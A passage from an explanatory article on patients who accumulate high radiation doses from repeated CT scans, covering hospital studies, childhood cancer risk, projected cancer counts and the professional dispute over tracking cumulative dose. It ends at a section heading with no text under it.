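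European hospitals reported lower figures to EuroSafe Imaging, a radiation protection campaign run by the European Society of Radiology. *Cumulative effective dose from recurrent CT examinations in Europe* (Frija, Damilakis and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.5% of 1.2 million CT patients reached 100 mSv between 2015 and 2018. The share ranged from 0 to 2.72% between institutions. But the survey went to 605 people, and only 18 institutions supplied this figure. Most were academic hospitals with dose-tracking software, so they may not be typical. American reference levels for similar examinations were mostly 30% to 500% higher than European ones, which could explain part of the gap with the 324-hospital study.

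No child in the European survey reached 100 mSv. Westra, Ferretti and colleagues (2026) found that 0.20% of their own pediatric CT patients did, although 89% of the children in their study had only one or two scans. Most of the children with the highest totals had catastrophic illnesses or were overweight adolescents.

Marco Brambilla, an Italian medical physicist, has tried to make hospitals' figures comparable by fixing both the period and the group of patients. *Optimisation of protection in the medical exposure of recurrent adult patients* (Brambilla, Berton and colleagues, 2024) compared nine similar hospitals in northern Italy. The share of CT patients who reached 100 mSv in a single year ranged from 0.1% to 5.1% across the hospitals, a 50-fold difference. Over three years, it ranged from 1.1% to 11.4%.

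*European multicenter study on recurrent imaging practice in computed tomography* (Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues, 2026) then applied the method to 31 facilities in 18 countries. The 711,749 patients were all adults who had a CT in 2023, and the median age at each facility was between 61 and 72. The average share of patients reaching 100 mSv in a single year rose from 0.53% in 2022 to 0.67% in 2024.

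At Massachusetts General Hospital, by contrast, the number of patients passing 100 mSv in a year rose before 2020 and has fallen since. Ferretti, Mercaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing trends in patients undergoing recurrent CT examinations and cumulative doses*, looked at 403,997 patients over 11 years and found that 6.6% had reached 100 mSv. The researchers don't know whether the fall came from a change in doctors' habits or in the hospital's mix of patients.

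| Study | Patients counted | Period | Share at 100 mSv or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 hospitals, mostly American | 2.5 million CT patients | 1 to 5 years | 1.33% |
| French national sample | 319,187 CT patients | 1, 3 and 6 years | 0.49%, 1.44% and 2.25% |
| Frija and colleagues, 18 institutions | 1.2 million CT patients | 2015 to 2018 | 0.5% (range 0 to 2.72%) |
| Brambilla, Berton and colleagues, 9 hospitals | Adults who had a CT in a given year | 1 year | 0.1% to 5.1% |
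| The same 9 hospitals | The same, followed for longer | 3 years | 1.1% to 11.4% |
| Ferretti and colleagues, 1 hospital | 403,997 CT patients | 11 years | 6.6% |
| Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues, 31 facilities | Adults who had a CT in a given year | 1 year | 0 to 2.9% |
| The same 31 facilities | 711,749 adults who had a CT in 2023 | 3 years | 0 to 8.6% |

### One hospital, three percentages

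The choice of denominator can matter as much as the period. *Recurrent CT imaging and strategies for patient radiation protection* (Jreije, Krynke and Gricienė, 2026) gives more detail on patients at a Vilnius hospital that took part in the 31-facility study. Of the 25,864 adults who had a CT there in 2023, 2.2% reached 100 mSv within that year and 6.5% did so between 2022 and 2024. The three-year figure is only 2.1% if the denominator is everyone who had a CT there during those three years.

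Suppose that 300 people each have one scan, spread evenly over three years, and another ten people have scans every year and all pass 100 mSv. Ten of the 310 patients, or 3.2%, have then passed 100 mSv. A count limited to people scanned in the middle year includes all ten frequent patients but only 100 of the others, so it gives 9.1%.

Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues prefer to start with the patients from a single year, because they think the other method underestimates recurrent imaging. But their method overrepresents people who have scans often, so although it is good for comparing hospitals, it is poor for estimating the chance that someone who has a CT will accumulate more than 100 mSv.

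The Vilnius hospital's total of 78,258 patients is the sum of three yearly counts, so anyone scanned in all three years is counted three times. This makes the 2.1% too low. Jreije and colleagues give 3.6% for the same group of 1,633 high-dose patients, which doesn't match their own total.

### Why similar hospitals differ

In the nine Italian hospitals, the share of patients who came back for more scans varied only from 23% to 38%. That range can't easily explain a 50-fold difference in high-dose patients, so the dose per patient must have varied widely. Among the 31 European facilities, one had no patient above 100 mSv in three years, although 56% of its patients had more than one scan. At another, only 31% had more than one scan, but 4.7% passed 100 mSv.

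In Vilnius, 68% of the high-dose patients reached 100 mSv with fewer than five CTs. To reach 100 mSv in four scans, a patient must receive an average of at least 25 mSv per scan, more than twice the typical dose for a CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Some of those patients might have had the same scans and stayed below 100 mSv if the hospital had used less radiation per scan.

Hospitals also differ in the kinds of patients they treat. A cancer or trauma centre will have more high-dose patients than a general hospital with equally careful staff. Frija and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from scanner settings and how much from the severity of disease.

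The trend in very high single doses is worrying. Rehani, Mataac and colleagues (2025), in *Are high-dose CT examinations on the rise?*, found that the share of examinations delivering at least 50 mSv rose from 0.25% in 2017 to 0.86% in 2022. They blame newer scanners, which have powerful X-ray tubes but too few safeguards for heavy patients. UW Medicine reported that typical American doses had fallen over the past decade, which is consistent with this finding because the average can fall while rare, very high doses become more common.

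All these counts are sensitive to errors in the dose estimates. If the true doses in the 324-hospital study were 20% lower than estimated, only patients with an estimated 125 mSv or more would have reached 100 mSv. The median high-dose patient had an estimated 130 mSv, so nearly half the group could have received less than 100 mSv.

### Younger patients with long lives ahead

Madan Rehani, who has co-written many of these studies, is most concerned about patients who will live long enough to develop a cancer from their scans. Rehani (2026), in *An unprecedented era with patients receiving high (≥100 msv) cumulative doses*, estimates that each year the high-dose group gains nearly half a million patients under 60 whose diseases do not substantially shorten life.

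The estimate of half a million is extrapolated from hospital studies and is hard to reconcile with earlier estimates. In 2021 Vassileva and Holmberg put the worldwide total at about 0.9 million high-dose patients, around a fifth of them under 50. In Vilnius, about a third of high-dose patients were under 60. If that share held worldwide, about 300,000 of the 0.9 million would be under 60, before excluding those with fatal illnesses. For half a million to remain after that exclusion, the total would have to be well over 1.5 million a year.

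The total may well have grown that much. Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues cite an 82% increase in CT examinations worldwide over the past decade, and Rehani now writes of millions of people receiving such doses every year. But almost all the patients in the studies that Vassileva and Holmberg reviewed were American or European. Less than 0.2% came from Asia and Africa combined, and none came from Latin America, so half a million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

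Many of these younger patients have illnesses that flare up repeatedly. Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, often begins in early adulthood. Brower and Rehani report that in imaging studies, 10% to 30% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease had passed 50 mSv. In one group of emergency patients, 12% reached 100 mSv in five years, and many of them were under 50.

Some of this radiation brings little benefit. Brower and Rehani describe a study of 356 people who came to an emergency department with suspected kidney stones. Within ten months, 79% had at least two abdominal CTs and 15% had at least four. Other research suggests that repeat scans for stones rarely change treatment. A trial comparing ultrasound with CT found that ultrasound was no worse for the first diagnosis and exposed patients to less radiation.

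Other patients reach very high doses because they are in immediate danger. The highest total in Vilnius in 2023 was 822 mSv, in a patient whose severe pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) caused a series of complications. Pancreatitis was the second most common reason for scanning patients who passed 200 mSv there, and those patients' average age was 55.

### Patients who already have cancer

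Cancer is the most common reason for a high cumulative dose. Of the 3,405 high-dose adults whose illness Frija and colleagues could classify, 58% had cancer, 21% were trauma patients and 14% had a chronic disease. Brower and Rehani report that about 90% of one American group had a history of cancer. Oncologists measure tumours on repeated CTs to see whether a treatment is working, and later use scans to check for a relapse. Drug trials often specify the scans in advance, so doctors have little freedom to skip one.

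These patients' risk of a radiation-induced cancer is usually lower than an estimate based on dose alone. Suppose a woman of 65 has received 100 mSv during treatment for advanced cancer. The rounded coefficient gives an added risk of 0.5%, and her age roughly halves it to 0.25%. If she also has an 80% chance of dying from her existing disease before a new cancer could develop, the risk falls to about 0.05%. Frija and colleagues also expect little harm from high doses in oncology, though they do not make this calculation.

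That reasoning doesn't apply to patients who are cured. Someone with a history of cancer may have had a tumour removed 20 years ago. Children with lymphoma are the clearest exception, because most now survive and many have had repeated scans. Vassileva and Holmberg cite one study in which 83% of 29 children received more than 100 mSv and another in which 27% of 78 did. If a child is twice as sensitive to radiation as average, 100 mSv adds a risk of about 1%, and a cured child has decades in which a cancer could appear. A doctor needs to know how long a patient is likely to live, and a history of cancer is a poor guide to that.

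### Brain and blood cancers after childhood scans

The risks described so far were estimated with a model. Researchers who have tried to observe them directly have mostly studied children, who are more sensitive to radiation and rarely get cancer for other reasons, so a small excess is easier to see.

In a brain cancer study for EPI-CT, a European project coordinated by the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, Michael Hauptmann and his colleagues followed 658,752 people who had at least one CT before the age of 22. They came from 276 hospitals in nine countries, according to AuntMinnie's *CT radiation exposure increases brain cancer risk in children*. The researchers reconstructed the dose to each person's brain from old machine settings. Of the people followed, 165 later developed brain cancer.

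Such studies usually report the excess relative risk, the proportional increase in the cancer rate for a given dose. If β is the excess relative risk per 100 mGy and D is the organ dose in mGy, the rate compared with that of an unexposed child is

RR = 1 + β × D / 100.

EPI-CT found a β of 1.27 for brain cancer, so a child whose brain received 50 mGy would have about 1.6 times the usual rate. The usual rate is very low, so the extra risk is small. Diagnostic Imaging puts it at about one brain cancer per 10,000 children in the period from 5 to 15 years after a head CT.

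A companion EPI-CT study by Bosch de Basea Gomez and colleagues, also from 2023, followed nearly 950,000 people and found a β of 1.96 for cancers of the blood and lymph system, based on the dose to the bone marrow.

Results from other studies mostly agree on brain tumours but are less consistent on blood cancers. AuntMinnie's *CT scans may be linked to brain cancer in kids* reports that a Dutch study found a β of 0.86 for brain tumours but no clear link between CT and leukaemia. The Dutch patients are also included in EPI-CT, so the two brain results are not independent. Healio's *Exposure to CT radiation increases risk for childhood brain tumors* (2025) reports that a nationwide Finnish study found more brain tumours after CTs of the head or neck, though the researchers wanted more precise doses. A Taiwanese study found no raised risk after one scan, but children who had four or more before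 age six had 2.3 times the risk of brain tumours, leukaemia and non-Hodgkin lymphoma combined, according to Health Imaging.

The largest North American evidence comes from a single group of about 3.7 million children born between 1996 and 2016 in Ontario and six American health systems. Rebecca Smith-Bindman and her colleagues studied this group in *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and counted every kind of medical imaging that uses radiation. HealthDay's *radiation exposure from medical imaging linked to hematologic cancer risk in children* (2025) reports 2,961 blood cancers in the group.

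*Medical Imaging of Children/Adolescents and Risk of Cancer* (Guts and Growth, 2025) reports that children whose bone marrow had received 15 to 30 mGy, the dose from one or two head CTs, had 1.8 times the risk of blood cancer of unexposed children. Those who had received at least 30 mGy had 25.6 extra blood cancers per 10,000 by the age of 21, according to *medical imaging linked to blood cancers* (Awesome Capital, 2025). The rate in the whole group works out to about 17 per 10,000 over 21 years. The researchers attributed 10.1% of all the blood cancers to imaging.

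In November 2026 Diana Miglioretti and her colleagues published results on brain and other central nervous system tumours in the same group of children. They found 1,536 malignant tumours over a median follow-up of 12.3 years. A typical head CT gave the brain 66 mGy, and the researchers estimated one extra tumour by age 21 for every 1,266 head CTs. The most detailed account of the results is Лищук (2026), *Риск педиатрического рака центральной нервной системы повысился после лучевых исследований*.

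### Did the scans cause the tumours?

An undiagnosed tumour can be the reason for a scan. If a child has headaches from a slow-growing brain tumour, a doctor may order a CT that misses it, and a later scan may find it. The records then show a CT followed by a brain tumour, although the radiation did not cause it. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, and they guard against it by excluding scans done shortly before the diagnosis.

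EPI-CT required patients to be free of cancer for at least five years after their first CT. Miglioretti's team ignored exposures in the two years before a diagnosis, and the blood cancer study used a gap of only six months. Leukaemia can appear sooner after radiation than solid tumours do, but a study with a six-month gap could still count scans that doctors ordered because of early symptoms.

Miglioretti's team found the same β for brain tumours as EPI-CT, 1.27, despite the shorter gap. This is good evidence that reverse causation doesn't explain the whole association. If it did, a longer gap should have weakened the result.

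Underlying illness can also distort estimates of the harm from scans. Some inherited conditions both cause tumours and lead to many scans, and children with Down's syndrome have a much higher risk of leukaemia. The blood cancer study reported results for children without Down's syndrome, but nobody can identify every child with an inherited risk.

The November results show a sign of this problem. Children with brain doses of only 1 to 5 mGy had 1.71 times the risk of unexposed children, but a β of 1.27 predicts only about 1.04 times the risk at 3 mGy. Such a small dose is unlikely to have caused that large an increase, and those children probably differed from unexposed children in other ways.

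| Dose to the brain (mGy) | Observed risk compared with no exposure |
|---|---|
| Above 0, below 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.71 |
| 5 to 50 | 1.86 |
| 50 to 75 | 2.30 |
| 75 to 100 | 2.02 |
| 100 to 150 | 2.81 |
| 150 or more | 3.85 |

The risk still rises with dose among children who had some imaging. Those with 150 mGy or more had over twice the risk of those with 1 to 5 mGy. Sicker children have more scans, so illness could explain part of this rise too, but the rise is harder to explain away than a simple difference between scanned and unscanned children. Most likely, radiation caused some of the extra tumours and the estimate of one per 1,266 scans is too high.

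Comparing the new estimate with ICRP's model also suggests caution. A head CT delivers an effective dose of roughly 2 mSv, which in that model gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000 for a young child. The new estimate is about four times higher, even though it counts only one group of tumours and stops at age 21. Either ICRP's average badly understates the risk to a child's brain, or something besides radiation has inflated the estimate, or both.

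UCSF's *Study Assesses Cancers in Children Exposed to Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that the blood cancer team called imaging invaluable and suggested ultrasound or MRI where they would work as well. Hauptmann and his Dutch colleagues acknowledged that the children who had CTs may have had more brain tumours to begin with, but maintained that the data as a whole point to radiation.

Even the highest estimate, one in 1,266 or about 0.08%, would leave many decisions unchanged. If a child has a 1% chance of a dangerous bleed that only a CT would reveal in time, the scan is clearly worthwhile. The estimate is a strong reason to watch the child for a few hours instead if that chance is only 0.02%.

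### Evidence for adults

Studies of children are of little use for estimating the risk to the typical high-dose patient, who is over 60. For adults, the closest evidence comes from people who accumulated small doses at work. In 2023 Richardson and his colleagues published a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, or about 5% per 100 mGy.

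If 20% of people die of solid cancers anyway, a 5% relative increase adds about one percentage point. That is twice the 0.5% that ICRP's rounded coefficient gives for 100 mSv. The workers received their doses gradually over many years, as many patients do, although each scan delivers its dose in seconds. They were also healthier than patients and younger than most, so the figure probably overstates the risk for someone who reaches 100 mSv at 70.

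### The projection of 103,000 cancers

In April 2025 Smith-Bindman and her colleagues published an estimate in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of how many cancers would eventually result from the 93 million CT examinations that 62 million Americans had in 2023. Landymore (2025), in *CT Scans Are Causing Quite a Bit of Cancer, Doctors Find*, gives the total as about 103,000. The researchers projected this number, rather than counting observed cancers, by estimating organ doses for each type of scan and applying a risk model that took account of the patient's age and sex.

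If Americans kept having CTs at this rate, the scans could eventually cause about 5% of the country's cancers. Scans of the abdomen and pelvis account for 37,500 of the projected cases. Children account for about 9,700, a far larger share than their share of the scans, but most of the cases would be in adults because they have many more scans.

A similar projection for 2007 was about 29,000. The number of scans has risen by only about 30% since then, so most of the increase must come from differences in the researchers' estimates of dose and risk.

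The American College of Radiology and AAPM both responded, according to AuntMinnie's *Smith-Bindman unpacks NEJM pediatric CT study*. The College objected that the number came from statistical modelling rather than patients' outcomes. Smith-Bindman is connected to a company that makes dose software, which is a reason to check her assumptions but not to reject her result.

The objection about modelling is valid but limited. The projected total depends on extending the linear model down to the dose of a single scan. If the true risk per millisievert were a third as high, the projection would be about 34,000, and if it were three times as high, about 309,000. If there were a threshold above the dose of most scans and the body fully repaired the damage between scans, hardly any of the projected cancers would occur.

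Smith-Bindman's later study of blood cancers partly answers the College. Miglioretti, who worked on both childhood studies, described its evidence as "directly observed", and AuntMinnie reports that the team found a higher risk even below 50 mGy. These findings support the view that diagnostic doses can cause cancer in children, but they don't confirm the figure of 103,000, which mostly concerns adults.

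The projection also leaves out the benefit of the scans. It implies about one cancer for every 900 examinations, though many of these cancers would appear decades later and not all would be fatal. If the average scan cut the patient's chance of dying soon by more than 1 in 900, CT would prevent more deaths than it caused, even on this estimate. Nobody has measured that average, and it would not show which scans were worthwhile.

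The useless scans matter most. In the seven-country European audit, 8% of the requests that radiologists could score were inappropriate. If the same share of US scans were inappropriate and carried average doses, they would account for about 8,000 of the 103,000 projected cancers. Amy Berrington, who co-led the projection, told reporters that the aim was to get patients to ask whether they need each scan, not to frighten them.

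### How much of the harm a cap would prevent

Most of the projected cancers would occur in people far below 100 mSv. The patients in the 324-hospital study had 4.8 million CT examinations. If each delivered an average of 10 mSv, their combined dose was

4,800,000 × 0.01 Sv = 48,000 person-sieverts,

where a person-sievert is one sievert to one person, or the same total spread over many people. The 33,000 high-dose patients had a median of 130 mSv, so together they received about 4,300 person-sieverts, or 9% of the total. Under the linear model, the other 91% of the expected cancers would fall on patients who never reached 100 mSv.

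A cap of 100 mSv would have removed only the dose above 100 mSv that each high-dose patient received. At about 30 mSv per patient, that comes to 1,000 person-sieverts, or 2% of all patients' combined dose. The true share is somewhat higher, because a few patients received many times the median. Reducing the dose of every scan by 10% would have prevented about five times as many cancers without denying any patient a scan.

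## The dispute over tracking patients' cumulative dose

A cap of 100 mSv would prevent only a small part of the harm from CT, and none of the professional bodies arguing over cumulative dose has asked for one. A hospital can record a patient's total dose and show it to the doctor ordering the next scan. Few people object to recording doses, and the dispute is mostly over whether the total should influence the doctor's decision.

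### Two statements in 2021

In the early 2010s the IAEA's Smart Card project encouraged countries to track patients' exposure. Researchers built prototype cards, but the project also looked to hospitals' electronic records. The IAEA and six other organizations, including the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, agreed in a joint statement that tracking was useful, especially for CT and X-ray-guided procedures. They expected it to cut duplicate tests, improve decisions about whether an exam is justified, and supply data for research. Brower and Rehani credit the project with helping bring dose-tracking software to market.

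That software showed how many patients were exceeding a cumulative dose of 100 mSv, and the IAEA called two technical meetings about these patients. According to the IAEA, 93 people from 32 countries attended the second meeting, in October 2020.

The dispute became public in May 2021, when the IAEA and eight other organizations issued the *Joint Position Statement and Call for Action for Strengthening Radiation Protection*. The eight included the European Society of Radiology and an association of European radiation regulators. They wanted hospitals to install automatic systems that could track each patient's procedures, estimated effective dose or organ doses over time. One of the eight was a trade association for the imaging and healthcare software industries, which stood to gain from that recommendation.

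The IAEA and its partners qualified the proposal, which included no limit on anyone's cumulative dose. They wanted clinical specialists to help make sure that a radiation history would be relevant and practical for doctors. They warned that too much attention to risk could frighten patients and referrers into declining justified scans.

In August, AAPM (2021) replied in a joint statement with the American College of Radiology and the Health Physics Society. They advised doctors to decide on clinical grounds, including what earlier images showed, and to disregard the dose from earlier scans. Five more societies endorsed this position. The press release, which Medical Xpress (2021) republished, presented it as opposing cumulative dose limits, although the IAEA hadn't proposed any.

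AAPM made a similar jump in its statement when it reasoned that, because dose limits are inappropriate for patients, doctors should not use past doses in medical decisions. That doesn't follow, since a doctor can consider a total without treating it as a limit. AAPM has two better reasons. Under the linear model, past dose does not change the risk of the next scan. AAPM also fears that cumulative figures would damage care "unintentionally or by institutional or regulatory policy", which in effect predicts that the total will end up being used as a limit.

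The two camps agree on more than their statements suggest.

| Proposal | IAEA and its partners | AAPM and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Use dose data to improve scanner settings | For | For |
| Give doctors earlier images and reports | For | For |
| Track skin dose from X-ray-guided procedures | For | For |
| Use a patient's total dose in deciding on the next scan | For, as one consideration | Against |
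| Cap a patient's total dose | Not proposed | Against |

### Attempts to settle it

In February 2023 the IAEA brought the organizations together to look for common ground. While those organizations were working on a paper, the UK Health Security Agency and the British Institute of Radiology sided with AAPM in July 2023, agreeing that clinical need should decide whether a patient has a scan, with an exception for repeated high-dose procedures on the same area. They valued monitoring systems for optimization but pointed out that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for medical equipment, had no standard for estimating effective dose.

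The IAEA's meeting led to *Recurrent medical imaging exposures for the care of patients* (Frush, Vassileva and colleagues, 2024). Its 22 authors included Madan Rehani, who wants tracking, and Mahadevappa Mahesh, who had defended the American statement on behalf of the American College of Radiology. The group described the difference between the two statements as an apparent one, and its recommendations stressed the patient's say in decisions and the obligations between patient and doctor.

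The central disagreement remained. In the same year, Mahesh chaired a revision of AAPM's questions and answers, in which AAPM still calls it inappropriate to use cumulative effective dose when judging whether a patient needs a scan. Donald Frush, the paper's lead author, discussed the subject that November in *Understanding Radiation Dosage and the Benefits of Medical Imaging* (2024), a podcast from the dose-software company Imalogix. In its summary, the company calls it an open question how a patient's imaging history should affect the next decision.

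In February 2025, Frush and colleagues published a panel that presented both sides of the dispute. It grew out of a 2021 webinar, so its sharp contrasts may partly reflect positions from before the attempt at reconciliation.

The 2021 American statement is due to expire on December 31, 2026. AAPM still listed it in July 2026, and neither that list nor the August one showed a successor. Expiry may change little in practice, since the July list also included a statement on whole-body CT screening that had been due to expire at the end of 2024. A separate AAPM statement on imaging risks runs until the end of 2028, but it is about radiation risk in general. In it, AAPM advises that uncertain cancer predictions "should not unduly influence the decision for a justified procedure". If the 2021 statement lapses without a replacement, AAPM's advice on past doses will rest on its questions and answers.

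### The case for tracking

Tracking is most useful for patients whose future scans a doctor can still plan. Suppose a woman of 25 with Crohn's disease has received 60 mSv in two years from three hospitals. Her next CT is no more dangerous than anyone else's, but the total is a sign that she may need many more scans, and her doctors should consider using MRI for all of them. Jenia Vassileva of the IAEA makes a modest version of this argument in the panel that Frush and colleagues published. She accepts that doctors should justify a scan primarily by its own benefit and risk, but thinks the patient's history can add to that judgement.

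David Larson would answer that a list of the woman's scans would do the same job. It often would, but a list does not show whether an abdominal CT delivered 8 mSv or 40. At the Vilnius hospital that Jreije and colleagues studied, 73 patients reached 100 mSv with only one CT examination in three years. A physicist who saw their dose records would ask what had happened in the scanner, but a list would make them look as if they had hardly been scanned.

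Patients may also want to know their cumulative dose. Armin Ansari of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argues on the panel that dose belongs in the health record that patients already have a right to. He thinks reporting it would show patients that someone is accountable for the radiation they receive, and could reveal whether some groups get worse care. This argument holds even if past dose should never affect a decision, because people are entitled to information about their own bodies even when their doctors don't need it.

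Ansari suggests giving patients a benchmark beside their dose figure, as laboratories do with blood tests. The comparison is imperfect because the normal range for blood sugar comes from healthy people, while CT dose has no healthy range, and a patient with cancer may be far above average for good reasons. Effective dose also describes a standard body rather than the individual patient's. A rough category with a sentence of explanation would mislead patients less than a precise figure such as "83.4 mSv".

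Research is the least controversial use of the data. The childhood cancer studies had to reconstruct doses from old machine settings. Routine records of organ dose, linked to health records, would make such work easier and help rule out reverse causation. Martha Linet, an epidemiologist on the panel, would give priority to babies, children and young adults who have repeated higher-dose procedures. AAPM also supports this kind of research, which doesn't require showing a patient's total to the doctor ordering a scan.

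### The case against tracking

Ioannis Sechopoulos, who led the group that wrote AAPM's original questions and answers, objects that no good number exists to track. A head CT irradiates mainly the head, while the radioactive tracer for a PET scan spreads through the body. Effective dose can combine the two, but he considers it inappropriate for an individual patient. Organ doses would describe a patient's exposure better, but AAPM points out that doctors have no agreed way to use them and software makers have no common standard for calculating them. A patient's total could therefore change when her hospital changed its software.

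This is a strong objection to acting on small differences in dose. It is a much weaker objection to distinguishing a patient who has received about 20 mSv from one who has received about 400 mSv, because no plausible error in the method would reverse their order.

Larson doubts that a complete system is feasible. It would need a way to identify each patient everywhere, shared technical standards, permission to exchange data and permanent supervision, and a worldwide version would have to serve billions of patients over decades. Ansari replies that Medicare already gives each of its patients a unique identifier, which the United States could extend to everyone else. Larson's objection is also weaker for a single hospital that already owns the software. In the European survey by Frija and colleagues, 53 of 70 respondents had a dose-tracking system. But a local total omits scans done elsewhere,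 and a doctor may mistake it for the patient's whole history.

The most serious worry is that patients will go without scans they need. Sechopoulos expects some patients to become anxious about their cumulative dose and refuse a useful CT, and some doctors to choose a worse test. He also fears that insurers will misuse the data. He would keep dose data out of patients' medical records and store it in a separate database for the staff who adjust scanners. That would preserve most of the benefit for optimization and research, but it would not satisfy patients' right to know their dose.

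Brower and Rehani answer that thousands of hospitals have had cumulative dose data for years, and that there is no evidence it has prevented necessary imaging. This is only slightly reassuring, because hospitals rarely record scans that a doctor decided not to order. The lack of evidence may just mean that nobody has looked for those missing scans.

People concerned about high cumulative doses can take either side. Aaron Sodickson, who drew attention to such doses in 2009, helped write AAPM's questions and answers.

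### What doctors do with a dose history

Radiologists change their advice when they see a patient's imaging history, at least in hypothetical cases. *How radiation exposure histories influence physician imaging decisions* (2013) describes a survey in which radiologists at three American academic centres recommended imaging for an imaginary patient who had already had several CTs. Of the 578 radiologists asked, 322 replied, and 92% of those who replied counted the risk from the earlier scans in their decision.

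Most of them contradicted their own beliefs in doing so. The linear model implies that a doctor should ignore the earlier risk, and 196 of the 322 radiologists said they accepted that model. But only 27 of the 322 ignored the earlier risk, so at most 14% of those who accepted the model could have followed it. Only 13 of the 322, or 4%, understood what the model implied. Senior doctors were about as inconsistent as trainees.

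This is the best evidence for AAPM's position. If 96% of radiologists misunderstand what a dose history means under the usual model, giving dose histories to referrers, who generally know less about radiation, looks risky. But a survey about an imaginary patient can't show how many real scans doctors would refuse, or whether those scans would have been worth having.

Yee reports in *Referring physicians consider radiation risk when ordering CT* that Rehani and his colleagues asked 505 referring clinicians in 24 countries whether someone should regulate the number of CTs a patient has in a year. A third said yes, 36% said maybe and 28% said no. Among the four countries with the most participants, opposition ranged from 15% in Hungary to 43% in South Korea.

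Rehani was surprised that doctors would accept a restriction on their own ordering. Their answers are hard to interpret, though, because "regulation" could mean anything from a reminder to a ban on the fifth scan, and those who answered "maybe" can't be counted as supporters. Still, some of the third who said yes may well have had a real cap in mind, which no professional body in the dispute has proposed. Only 58% of the clinicians knew that current guidelines set no annual limit.

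The same survey found that 71% of clinicians considered information about earlier CTs. This would be good practice if they were considering the earlier images, but if they were considering the earlier dose, it would be the same mistake the radiologists made in 2013.

In real emergency departments, information about radiation has had little visible effect. In *Failure of Real-time Passive Notification about Radiation Exposure*, Polen, Rossi and colleagues (2016) tested an on-screen notice at Stanford's hospital. Whenever a doctor ordered a CT, the notice showed the scan's typical dose and the equivalent number of chest X-rays. Doctors ordered CTs in 14.9% of visits before the change and 15.8% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The notice did not require a response, and the researchers suspect that some doctors never read it.

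That notice gave the dose of the new scan but not the patient's imaging history. Polen and colleagues cite another study that came closer to testing the effect of tracking cumulative dose. Its ordering system reminded doctors if a patient had had five or more CTs in the past year, but the number of scans did not change significantly either.

These results weaken both sides' arguments. If doctors ignore tracking, it is unlikely to protect patients or to frighten doctors out of ordering useful scans. But neither study rules out harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of a hospital's CTs are for patients who have had five or more in the past year, and a reminder prevents one in ten of those scans. The hospital's total would fall by only 0.5%, and a study of this size would miss that drop even if all the prevented scans would have been useful.

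### Alerts

An alert is the mildest way to act on a patient's dose history. When the recorded dose passes a set threshold, the software displays a message, but the doctor can still order the scan. *Radiation Dose Management in Computed Tomography* describes a hospital where the order buttons are coloured by dose and a pop-up prompts the referrer to consider the reason for the scan, the area it covers and how often the patient has been scanned.

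Designers of an alert must choose whether to count scans or add up doses. Frija and colleagues prefer to count scans because they fear that doctors would come to see 100 mSv as a constraint. Brower and Rehani prefer dose because it varies so much between examinations. The Vilnius figures suggest that dose is better for finding heavily exposed patients. There, 68% of high-dose patients reached 100 mSv with fewer than five scans, so an alert at five scans would have missed them. If the aim is to prompt the doctor to look at earlier images, a count is enough, and it avoids showing a dose figure that people could mistake for a safety threshold.

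The advice in an alert probably matters more than what triggers it. In the trial by Doyle and colleagues, clinicians who saw decision-support alerts ordered 6% fewer of the targeted scans, and the effect lasted all year. The reduction was small, but the alerts gave clinicians a clinical reason to reconsider a scan, which a dose total doesn't.

An alert can become a cap without anyone deciding it should. A hospital might first require doctors to type a reason for overriding it, then require a senior colleague's approval, and then publish how often each doctor overrides it. Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. A doctor who dismisses a warning at 100 mSv leaves a record that a lawyer can produce if the patient develops cancer. If she refuses the scan and the patient dies of a condition the scan would have found, the link to the alert is harder to see.

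### Recurrent exposure reference levels

A recurrent exposure reference level is a benchmark for the dose patients accumulate in a year. It extends the diagnostic reference level, which covers one type of examination, to all of a patient's CTs. In the version that Brambilla and colleagues use, each hospital totals each CT patient's dose for the calendar year and finds the 75th percentile of those totals. The benchmark is the 75th percentile of the hospitals' figures.

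They chose this statistic because it tracks the share of patients who reach 100 mSv. Across their 31 European facilities, the best straight line was

I = 0.095 × Q − 0.90,

where Q is a facility's 75th percentile in mSv and I is the percentage of its patients who reach 100 mSv within the year. A facility with a Q of 17.6 mSv would expect about 0.8% of its patients to do so, and one with a Q of 26.6 mSv about 1.6%. The line accounts for 72% of the variation between facilities.

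The benchmark for the 31 facilities was 17.6 mSv, and seven of them clearly exceeded it. A facility above the benchmark should find out whether it has sicker patients, scans people with chronic illnesses too often or uses poor scanner settings. Earlier studies produced benchmarks of 25.7 mSv in Slovakia and 34.0 mSv in northern Italy, so a hospital at 25 mSv would be below both of those but above the new European figure. Like a diagnostic reference level, the benchmark only compares hospitals with one another, and nobody uses it to withhold a scan from a particular patient.

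Jreije and colleagues apply the idea to individual patients. They define the level as the 75th percentile of annual dose among patients who have repeated CTs, which was 36 mSv at their hospital in Vilnius. When a patient exceeds this level, doctors should review whether she needs further scans and how often, and consider ultrasound, MRI or lower-dose settings. The researchers say the level isn't a dose limit and shouldn't restrict care.

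The 36 mSv figure seems to be a three-year dose mistaken for an annual one. In the 31-facility study, the hospital with the same number of patients as Vilnius had a 75th percentile dose of 36.4 mSv over three years, but about 26 mSv in a single year. If so, an annual alert set at 36 mSv would miss many of the patients it was meant to find. AAPM complains about this kind of confusion over metrics.

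An alert set at the 75th percentile would, by definition, flag a quarter of the patients in the survey. In Vilnius, that would be about 2,300 of the 9,199 patients with repeated scans, four times as many as reached 100 mSv in 2023. Doctors might soon dismiss such a common warning.

Repeating the survey is also risky, because a quarter of patients will be above the new line however far doses have fallen. This puts useful pressure on a department that can improve its scanner settings. The pressure becomes harmful if a regulator or insurer penalizes the hospital for each patient above the line, because the easiest way to comply is to scan the sickest patients less or send them elsewhere.

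### Rehani's yellow light

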